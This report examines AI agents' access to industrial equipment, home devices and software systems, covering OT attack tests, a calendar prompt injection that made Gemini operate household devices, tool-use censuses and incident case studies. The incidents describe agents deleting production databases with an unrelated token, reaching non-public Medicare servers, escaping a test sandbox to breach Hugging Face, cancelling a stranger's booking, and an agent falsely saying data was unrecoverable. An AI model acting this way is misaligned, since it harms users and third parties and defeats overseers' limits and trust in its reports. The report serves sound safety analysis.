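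Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested frontier AI models on the whole attack route, using real equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia set up like a factory, with hundreds of IT and industrial devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight attack objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

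Existing permissions gave the models some of their access. One supervisory gateway had logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so access to the gateway gave the model a route to all of them. The models also relied largely on the devices' ordinary commands and default passwords.

Some safeguards worked. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Network barriers slowed the models, although the models often found another method. People also had to approve any action with a physical effect. That requirement protected the laboratory, but it would not restrain an attacker, because the attacker would be the one giving approval.

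The models met eight objectives, but that count doesn't show how many attempts they needed or how often they would succeed again. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary and notes that Booz Allen did not name the two models it used. Other researchers therefore can't compare these results directly with GPT 5.5's in *PLCBench*. The test does show that AI models can get from a network to a real, moving machine rather than a simulated one.

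### Household devices

An agent in a home may face neither of the barriers that stopped most runs in *PLCBench*. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that calendar invitations with hidden instructions could make Google's Gemini assistant operate household devices, including lights, window shutters and a boiler.

The assistant's smart-home tools were built to turn a simple request into a physical action, and its user had already connected the devices, so it didn't have to work out an unfamiliar interface or overcome a control loop. The attacker only needed to get text into the model's input, and could do that through the calendar.

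This is the reverse of the difficulty with PLCs. Much of the outcome depends on the model's skill when an agent has raw access to a controller, but even a weak model can cause a physical effect if it has a narrow tool that reliably produces it. Safety then depends more on who can influence the model and on which commands the device itself blocks.

### Robots and legitimate control

The abilities that help an agent misuse equipment can also help it do useful work. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a general vision-language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, to control two robot arms in a simulation. It learned from 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks involving gift boxes, and it output the arms' movements as ordinary text.

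On 1,000 new cases, the general model succeeded 56% of the time. A model designed for robots, π0.5, succeeded 59% of the time after training on the same demonstrations. With this many trials, a three-point difference could easily be chance. The general model took about 0.4 seconds to produce an action and received a new camera image every second, so it could keep up with these tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck expect more complex robots, such as humanoids with many motors, to need a more efficient way to represent movements.

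In one of Aggarwal and Welleck's navigation tests, an agent guided a camera through a 3D scene and stopped within three meters of its destination 87.3% of the time, averaged over two versions of the task. In another test, an agent reached its destination in 65.3% of trials by talking to a simulated guide. The agents had no robot-specific design. The researchers changed only the software that displayed the scene and carried out the commands, which is further evidence that a suitable tool can let a general model work in a new domain.

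None of these scores counts safety violations. A simulated arm that misses a box and one that strikes a person would both count as failures, although the second is much more serious. Successful runs can also be unsafe, since an agent might reach its destination by a route that a real robot should not take. To judge whether an agent is fit to run a machine, a plant owner would need to know how often and how severely it crosses safety limits, as well as how often it finishes the task.

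The four-tank process in *PLCBench* gives some indirect evidence about legitimate control. The goal is harmful but resembles an operator's job, which is to hold several connected variables within set ranges. Agents did this in 11 of the 33 runs in which they had changed a process-linked value. They worked against the controller and without documentation, so an authorized agent should find the job easier. But the benchmark required only 30 seconds of success, while a plant has to stay within its limits for months.

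### What each kind of test can show

Some of the disagreement between these results comes from the equipment used to produce them.

| Test setup | Example | What it can measure well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Aggarwal and Welleck's robot arms | Success rates over many trials, including failures too dangerous to allow in reality | Faults, delays and physical effects that the designers left out |
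| Hardware-in-the-loop | *PLCBench* | How real controllers respond, and where attempts fail | Damage to machinery and the behavior of a whole plant |
| Real equipment | Booz Allen's laboratory | Whether a command moves a machine, and which local settings stop it | Reliable rates for rare or destructive outcomes |

Full simulation is the cheapest way to run many test cases. Aggarwal and Welleck could test their arms on 1,000 cases, and an arm that failed cost nothing to repair. But the shared-interface comparison showed that a simulated controller made access look easier than it was on physical PLCs. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only the software PLC, they would have reported a success rate of 50.0% instead of 31.3%.

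Hardware-in-the-loop testing avoids some of that error while still letting researchers push a process into a dangerous state. Zhou and colleagues could overheat a heater repeatedly because it was simulated with an equation. But they had to reset and check each physical PLC after every run, since leftover values could have helped or hindered the next agent. The 240 runs took 118 hours of PLC time.

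Tests on real machines reveal obstacles that a designer might not think to simulate, such as the local setting that stopped the motor in Booz Allen's laboratory. For safety reasons, though, researchers usually have to stop before answering the most important question, which is how much harm the model could do. Booz Allen's model moved the arm in a controlled way after a person approved the movement, which shows only that the model could reach the arm.

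Tests on real equipment could include more of a working plant's protections without destroying anything. Operators could watch a simulated process through their usual screens while an agent manipulates a real PLC, with a separate safety system connected to its own sensors. Such a test would measure how often operators notice the manipulation in time, and whether they still do when the agent can alter what their screens display.

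## Which tools deployed agents have

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the agents' tools. How much the results matter outside the laboratory depends on which tools people connect to working agents and how closely they watch those agents. Nobody can see all of this activity, so researchers have counted published tools, sampled tool calls, read product documentation and questioned developers. Their figures differ partly because they counted different things.

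### A census of public tools

Stein's count is the largest and covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for repositories with at least one star and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description or tags, then added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, compared with about 4,900 public tools in January 2025.

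The same model then sorted the tools into CAISI's perception, reasoning and action categories, and matched each one to a type of work in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks. It labeled servers, rather than individual tools, as narrow or general-purpose because the tools on one server usually access the same environment.

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the period. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%. Stein's summary on the institute's blog gives the overall starting figure as 24%, but 27% is the better figure because it comes from the full paper, which sets out the method.

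About 51% of published tools are perception tools, which don't change anything, and 36% are action tools. The growth in downloads of action tools therefore reflects which tools people choose more than which ones developers write. Browser and computer-control tools account for much of that growth. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads while remaining about 21% of published servers, and servers that let an agent act made up 94% of general-purpose downloads.

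Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes of the work these tools support, using a survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people, money and their employer's reputation. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of the range, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts.

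The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein describes these servers as able to execute payments, but the accompanying chart covers servers with "any tools for payments", and the scale used to rate them starts with servers that only display information such as a payment history. The number that can move money may therefore be smaller. The scale's highest rating is for servers that let an agent send cryptocurrency directly, which is hard to reverse.

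Developers also use coding agents to build tools for other agents. Stein found signs of AI help in 28% of servers during their first month of development. Among new servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted any server with at least one sign, such as a configuration file for a coding agent, so the figures include servers that had minor help as well as those an agent wrote entirely.

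The method also misses some AI help. Stein ran a commercial AI-text detector on the introductory files of 197 repositories, and it flagged 85 as largely AI-generated. Stein's method had found signs of AI in only 24 of those. Some of the other 61 may be by people who wrote the code themselves and asked a chatbot for the documentation. If agents start writing tools as they need them, many of those tools will never appear on GitHub, and a census like this one will become less informative.

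### What downloads can and cannot show

A download records an installation, which may lead to thousands of tool calls or none. A coding agent that starts each job on a new virtual machine may install the same server every time, while an agent that uses a server hosted by someone else installs nothing. Stein found download data for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total.

The calculation also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has ten tools that write and two that read, one download adds ten uses to the action category and two to perception, even if the agent only reads. Because Stein recorded the tools of older servers in October 2025, the 27% figure for November 2024 is based on the tools those servers had almost a year later. The rise to 65% therefore reflects people moving to different servers and leaves out any action tools that developers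 added to existing ones.

Thirteen servers account for 79% of the NPM downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change the trend. The early figures are especially sensitive to such errors because monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

Stein checked the labels by asking people with graduate degrees in machine learning to classify samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, 78% of the task labels and 72% of the general-purpose labels. Raw agreement can be misleading when one category is very common, because people who always chose that category would often agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

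κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.7 for the action labels but only about 0.3, usually considered fair agreement, for the general-purpose labels and for the task labels on servers. The shift toward action tools is therefore better established than the shift toward general-purpose ones.

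The census leaves out private connectors and most use of hosted servers. *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them* (Aghajani, Melvær and Requena) reports that the content-management company Sanity logged 1.46 million calls to its own hosted MCP server between September 2025 and April 2026. Monthly calls grew from 7,400 to 521,000, and 91% of the activity was everyday work such as querying, editing and publishing. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but they show how much activity package downloads can miss.

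Many company agents also use connections that never appear in a public repository. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports on data from customers of Nudge Security, which sells tools for monitoring such connections. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven. These agents often run on the credentials of the employee who created them, so an agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can. Both the employee's actions and the agent's then appear in the logs under the employee's name.

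### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. It examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. The study used Claude to assess the domain, risk and independence of each call based on the surrounding conversation. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

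About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, but this is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, though some may have taken place in simulations, which Anthropic cannot reliably distinguish from real work.

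The small share of irreversible actions is compatible with the large share of action tools that Stein found. Editing a file counts as an action, but a programmer can usually restore the earlier version. Sending an email to a customer is harder to undo.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, from when Claude started working until it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase continued steadily between model releases, which suggests that better models were not its only cause. Users may also have trusted the agent with longer jobs as they gained experience.

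New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The extra interruptions could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

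*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an independent interview and survey study of software practitioners, also found that participants tended to supervise an agent less closely as they became more confident in it. One said that following the agent too closely defeated the purpose of using it. About 26% reported watching which files the agent read.

People seem to keep more control over the goal than over individual tool calls. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to attribute decisions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

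At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Several plans now default to auto mode, in which an automated check approves safe actions and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own tests. The study's approval rates are therefore a poor guide to how people use Claude Code now, even if its tools are the same.

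### Products, applications and developers

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used products, based on public documentation and correspondence with developers. Twenty of them support MCP. Capabilities vary by product type. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages, and eight of the thirteen enterprise products update customer records through dedicated connectors. Command-line agents edit files and run commands.

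Approval rules also vary. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments or logging in. Enterprise products often let people control an agent closely while designing it, but much less once it is running. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set an agent to run in the background without approval whenever a record changes.

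The index can't show what share of agents has write access, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that have it. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as law or medicine. They did not test the products, so they counted a safeguard if the company documented it, whether or not it works.

Most applications that use MCP don't require approval before each tool call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 of them on GitHub and found that 37.2% stop for approval before running a tool. Logging is used in 90.8%, but a log only helps after the call. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before a tool runs, while NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and records it. The MCP rules let developers decide whether to require approval.

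Surveyed developers describe tighter limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of those 86 answered a question about independent operation. In 68% of their systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-building events and their own networks, so the sample wasn't random, and they caution against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way on the 68%.

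The team also interviewed developers of 20 systems, 16 of which followed a structured workflow, with the sequence of tasks set by people in advance. One agent investigated faults in a live computer service but could only read from it and write a report for an engineer. Other agents could write, but only to a sandbox, where fixed checks ran before any change reached the live system. These developers used much the same commercial models as everyone else, but made their agents more reliable by restricting the agents' permissions.

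### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counts | Software's share | Evidence on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Published tools and server downloads | 67% of tools, 90% of downloads | None |
| Anthropic | Tool calls through one company's API | Nearly 50% of calls | A human appears to be involved in 73% of calls |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems | 48% of systems are in technology | 68% of systems take at most ten steps alone |
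| Majeed and colleagues | Applications on GitHub | Not reported | 37.2% of applications require approval before a tool runs |

Suppose a company has one coding agent that makes 95 tool calls a day and one invoice agent that makes five. Software accounts for half of the company's agents but 95% of its tool calls. If the coding agent also reinstalls its tools for every job while the invoice agent uses a hosted connector, software accounts for all of the tool downloads. All three figures are correct, but only the first measures the share of agents that do software work.

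The 90% figure is also high because people who install MCP packages tend to be developers. Smithery's usage counts include hosted servers. Stein puts the share of IT tools there at about 80% in the main text and at 65% or 75% in an appendix table, depending on the counting method. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, a system could belong to several fields, so the 48% in technology and the 44% in finance can overlap.

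The figures on human control also measure different things. A person who reads an agent's finished draft is involved, but doesn't approve each tool call. In an application without an approval step, one user may watch every action while another never looks. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so the average also depends on the mix of simple and complex tasks.

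Companies also differ in how much their users rely on plugins, which connect an agent to company tools and instructions. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial* reports OpenAI's figures for its business customers in June 2026. At the companies that used OpenAI's products most heavily, 21% of weekly users had used plugins, compared with 9% at companies in the middle of the range.

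Despite these differences, the studies agree that software work is the largest single use and that many deployed agents can change things as well as read them. They also suggest that most runs are short or involve a person at some point, though a small but growing number are long and independent. The evidence comes mainly from offices and software teams.

### Factories, hospitals and laboratories

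There is no reliable count of the factories, hospitals or laboratories that let AI agents change physical equipment or patient records. Stein found 59 public servers for industrial and agricultural processes, 19 for energy and 186 for healthcare, out of about 17,500 with a task label. These numbers are uncertain because a model assigned the labels. If it mislabeled just 1% of the roughly 12,000 software servers as industrial, that would be about 120 errors, more than the 59 industrial and agricultural servers found. A label also doesn't show whether a server can control physical equipment, since an energy tool might only look up electricity prices.

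The AI Agent Index leaves out products built for a single field, and Anthropic can't tell whether a call that appears to move a chemical reached a real laboratory. The remaining evidence is a set of examples, which can show that a kind of access exists but not how common it is.

Many industrial assistants make recommendations for people to act on. Siemens, for example, sells Industrial Copilot, which can draft PLC code for automation engineers. In that use, the plant's behavior changes only if an engineer loads the code, so the assistant needs no connection to the running controller. It can still contribute to an accident if the engineer misses an error.

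In healthcare, the clearest examples involve reading records and preparing paperwork. One system described in the interviews by Pan and colleagues helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, in a fixed order. Anthropic's sample included a group of calls that retrieved patient records for users. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave these calls an average of 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, which was among the highest risk averages. An agent that can only read records could still show one to the wrong person.

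Prescribing requires write access. Stein found some public tools for managing medication, but reports that medical tools typically support less consequential tasks, such as processing images, and do not authorize prescriptions. Private systems may go further. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. Renewing a prescription is a narrower power than choosing a new drug, because a clinician has already prescribed the treatment, but the patient's condition may have changed since then.

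Automated laboratories offer clearer examples of agents that write to equipment. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a chemistry agent based on GPT-4, in the journal *Nature*. It searched for information, read equipment documentation and wrote code that made a liquid-handling robot and a heater run two well-known types of reaction. People still moved the sample plates between instruments. This was a research demonstration, so it is weak evidence about ordinary laboratories. Anthropic's sample contains a group of tool calls for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals. These calls averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, but some or all of them may have been simulated.

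### From advice to control in data centers

In one well-documented case, an AI system went from giving advice to controlling physical equipment before language-model agents existed. Google's data centers use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from their servers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how changes to this equipment would affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the operating limits.

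In 2016, the system recommended changes to settings and operators applied them by hand, which took work and limited how often the settings could change. DeepMind tested the system by switching its recommendations on and off at a live data center, and reported that they cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

By 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the ones that would save the most energy within its safety limits. DeepMind reported savings of about 12% when direct control began and about 30% after some months. The 30% and the earlier 40%, both DeepMind's own figures, come from different trials under different conditions, so they don't show that direct control saved less energy than advice did.

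DeepMind added several safeguards when it gave the AI system write access. The AI system discarded actions if their effects were too uncertain, and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data center's local control system then checked each instruction before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time. If they did, or if the AI system failed, ordinary automatic rules would take over.

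The cooling system could take far fewer actions than an agent with a shell because it could adjust only certain equipment. Its inputs were sensor readings, so nobody could redirect it by sending it an email. DeepMind also kept it within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings to make the cooling more reliable.

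## Incident reports: what access turned an error into damage

Google's cooling system could act only within limits that two separate systems checked. The table below compares six incidents in which the agent had weaker limits or got past the ones it had. Companies, officials or reporters have described the agent's access in each case in some detail.

| Incident | Task | Access the agent used | What it did | What ended it | Could anyone undo it? |
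|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Software development, with changes frozen | Write access to a live database | Deleted business records | The deletion finished | Yes, the user restored the data |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Fixing a technical issue | An engineer's role, with broader permissions than expected | Interrupted one cloud service | Not reported | Service resumed after about 13 hours |
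| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test environment | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | Deleted the live database | The deletion finished | Yes, the hosting company restored the data |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Finding public statistics | A public interface, with no account or password | Read internal files and created a small test file | Not reported | Not the reading |
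| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A test of hacking ability | Stolen and publicly exposed credentials | Read internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face's security team | Only in part |
| Gym booking, reported August 2026 | Booking a class | A service that didn't check who was cancelling | Removed a stranger from a waiting list | The cancellation went through | Not by the agent |

In the four cases of ordinary work (Replit, Kiro, PocketOS and the gym), nothing stopped the agent before it made the damaging change.

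### Mistakes during ordinary work

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform for building and running software with a coding agent. He had imposed a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database anyway, along with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent evidently still had write access during the freeze.

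Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from production. Programmers test changes in a development environment and serve customers from a production environment, so a mistake in development shouldn't affect production. Replit has since begun automatically separating the development and production databases.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't use the platform's rollback function to recover his data. He tried anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

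In December 2025, Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses, was helping to resolve an issue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment." TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

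Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer using it had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions.

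PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before release. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

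The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains through Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their schedules from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data, including the bookings, within about three days, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

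The gym case had much lower stakes, but the person who lost out had no connection with the agent. A Melbourne man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list.

IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says Andrew took the first place. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* says he moved from fourth to third, which is more plausible, since removing one person moves everyone behind them up one place. When he asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it couldn't, because it could remove another customer through the booking service but not put that customer back.

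### Agents that reached systems outside their task

In the Hugging Face case, the agents had access that nobody intended to give them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), it had limited the agents' network access to installing software packages. It had also made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack work and left off the filters that normally block it.

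The agents gained access to the open internet and then to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test and took some from the company's production database. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. In two of those accounts they only read data, and they used the other two to support their activities.

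Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models. The company replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. This ended the agents' access, but nothing can undo the disclosure of data they had already read, so an intrusion can do lasting harm even if it changes very little.

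The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted a weekend, and the company's analysts worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. Defenders had time to notice the intrusion and contain it. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the database, so there was no time to intervene. Monitoring can limit the damage from a long series of actions, but when one call is enough, the only protection is a limit already in place or a way to reverse the result.

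The PocketOS agent needed only to find a token and send one valid request, while the Hugging Face intrusion took advanced models and a great deal of computing. As with household devices and PLCs, the model's skill mattered most where access was hard to gain.

In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent had the much more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. On June 19, after failing to get the information elsewhere, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

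Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had used the public reporting interface without a private account or password. It read portions of program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything.

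The test file was trivial, but creating it showed that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. A researcher looking up statistics needs neither internal files nor write access. This access didn't come from the agent's credentials, so reviewing only those would have missed the risk.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organizations during its own misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which came from only 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. Those runs were cybersecurity tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an office agent would take such actions.

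### How the PocketOS deletion could have gone differently

Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion gives enough detail to compare several safeguards. The comparison assumes the agent would still have tried to delete the volume.

If the token had given read-only access, Railway would have refused the request and the database would have survived. The agent might have reported that it was stuck or looked for another credential. But Crane created the token to change domain settings, which a read-only token couldn't do. He could have kept a separate token for domain changes somewhere the agent couldn't read.

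A narrower credential could also have prevented the deletion, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether one was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had blanket authority. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave this token more access than its job required.

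A token confined to staging would have made the agent's guess correct, since it couldn't have affected production. But Crane presumably needed to manage the domains of his live service, which would have required access to production, and a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the volume. Preventing that would have required a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes limits on where ordinary tokens work, but he doesn't say that customers could limit them to particular operations.

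A separate backup could have greatly reduced the loss, though it would not have stopped the deletion. The latest backup Crane could restore by himself was three months old. If he had exported the database every night to another provider, he would have lost at most about a day of bookings. The export would have needed its own credential, stored away from the agent, because an agent with authority over both copies could have deleted both.

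Railway warns in its documentation that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and recommends keeping separate exports. Abdelwahab says the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. PocketOS therefore did have a separate copy, but Crane couldn't restore it himself, and for more than a day he couldn't find out whether it existed. A backup he could use immediately would have shortened the disruption as well as protecting the data.

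Delayed deletion would have solved the problem with the least change to how the agent worked. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. The agent's choice of tool therefore determined whether its mistake was easy to undo.

In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a loss on April 13, a Railway employee had recently told another customer that deletion through the API was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. No one in the thread said that an agent was involved. The employee's answer suggests that PocketOS couldn't have counted on getting its data back. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

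The delay doesn't cover every way of losing data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply said the PocketOS case was different because the agent had deleted the whole volume, which left Railway with a snapshot. An agent with a database password could therefore cause a similar loss without triggering the new delay.

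Of these measures, only limits on the credential would have prevented the outage. Delayed deletion and a separate backup would have allowed a faster recovery, and they would also have helped if a person or an ordinary script had made the same mistake.

### Was the agent or the access control at fault?

Amazon blames the Kiro interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable."

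Both explanations can be true, because the role allowed the agent to delete the environment and the agent chose to do so. Like Hardy's confused deputy, Kiro acted with authority granted for other purposes. Either a narrower role or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the interruption.

Amazon is right that this kind of failure doesn't require an agent, but using one could still have changed the risk. An engineer with the same role might almost never delete an environment to solve a small problem. If agents do so more often, replacing the engineer with an agent makes an existing permission more dangerous. Settling the question would require comparing how often engineers and agents with the same permissions choose destructive fixes, and Amazon hasn't published that comparison.

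Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. This doesn't settle the matter either, because peer review could catch a bad decision by an engineer as easily as one by an agent.

Accounts of the PocketOS loss disagree in a similar way. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes it partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane says he never knowingly made that decision because he didn't know what the token could do. He blames Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for accepting the deletion without confirmation. Abdelwahab acknowledges the excessive access and the missing delay, but says that agents act on interpretations of a task that can drift from what the user wanted.

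Each of these accounts comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service it interrupted. Railway sells hosting and promotes its own tools for agents. Crane had contacted lawyers and was accountable to customers. Their claims about permissions are more useful than their conclusions about blame, especially when a company admits a fault in its own product.

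The gym case also fits either description. IBTimes UK places the weakness in the booking software, which didn't enforce the limits its website showed to members. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), presents the incident as goal misalignment, in which an agent achieves what the user asked for in a way the user didn't intend. The agent should have checked with Andrew before sending the cancellation, which the software should have refused.

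CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents pursued the test's solutions in ways nobody wanted, and the test environment failed to contain them. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident is poor evidence of how its public products behave.

### What the reports leave out

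These cases can show how damage happened but not how often it happens. Ten database deletions in a year would be alarming among 1,000 agents with write access but much less so among 10 million. Nobody has published how many agents have access like Kiro's or the PocketOS agent's, or how many of them worked without causing harm.

Very large counts may not give a useful incident rate. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. Dividing the number of organizations by the number of runs would suggest that such incidents are extremely rare, but many of those runs may have had no access to outside systems, and the review was still under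 way. A useful denominator would include only runs in which the agent could have reached someone else's system.

The public also learns about only some incidents. Crane and Lemkin posted about theirs. The Kiro case became public through four unnamed people, and Amazon never released its internal report. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12 but didn't notify Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after it happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

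Outside investigators can also face limits on what they examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behavior behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed several signs of its models breaking out of test environments. The independent analysis therefore excluded much of the period when OpenAI could have prevented the breach.

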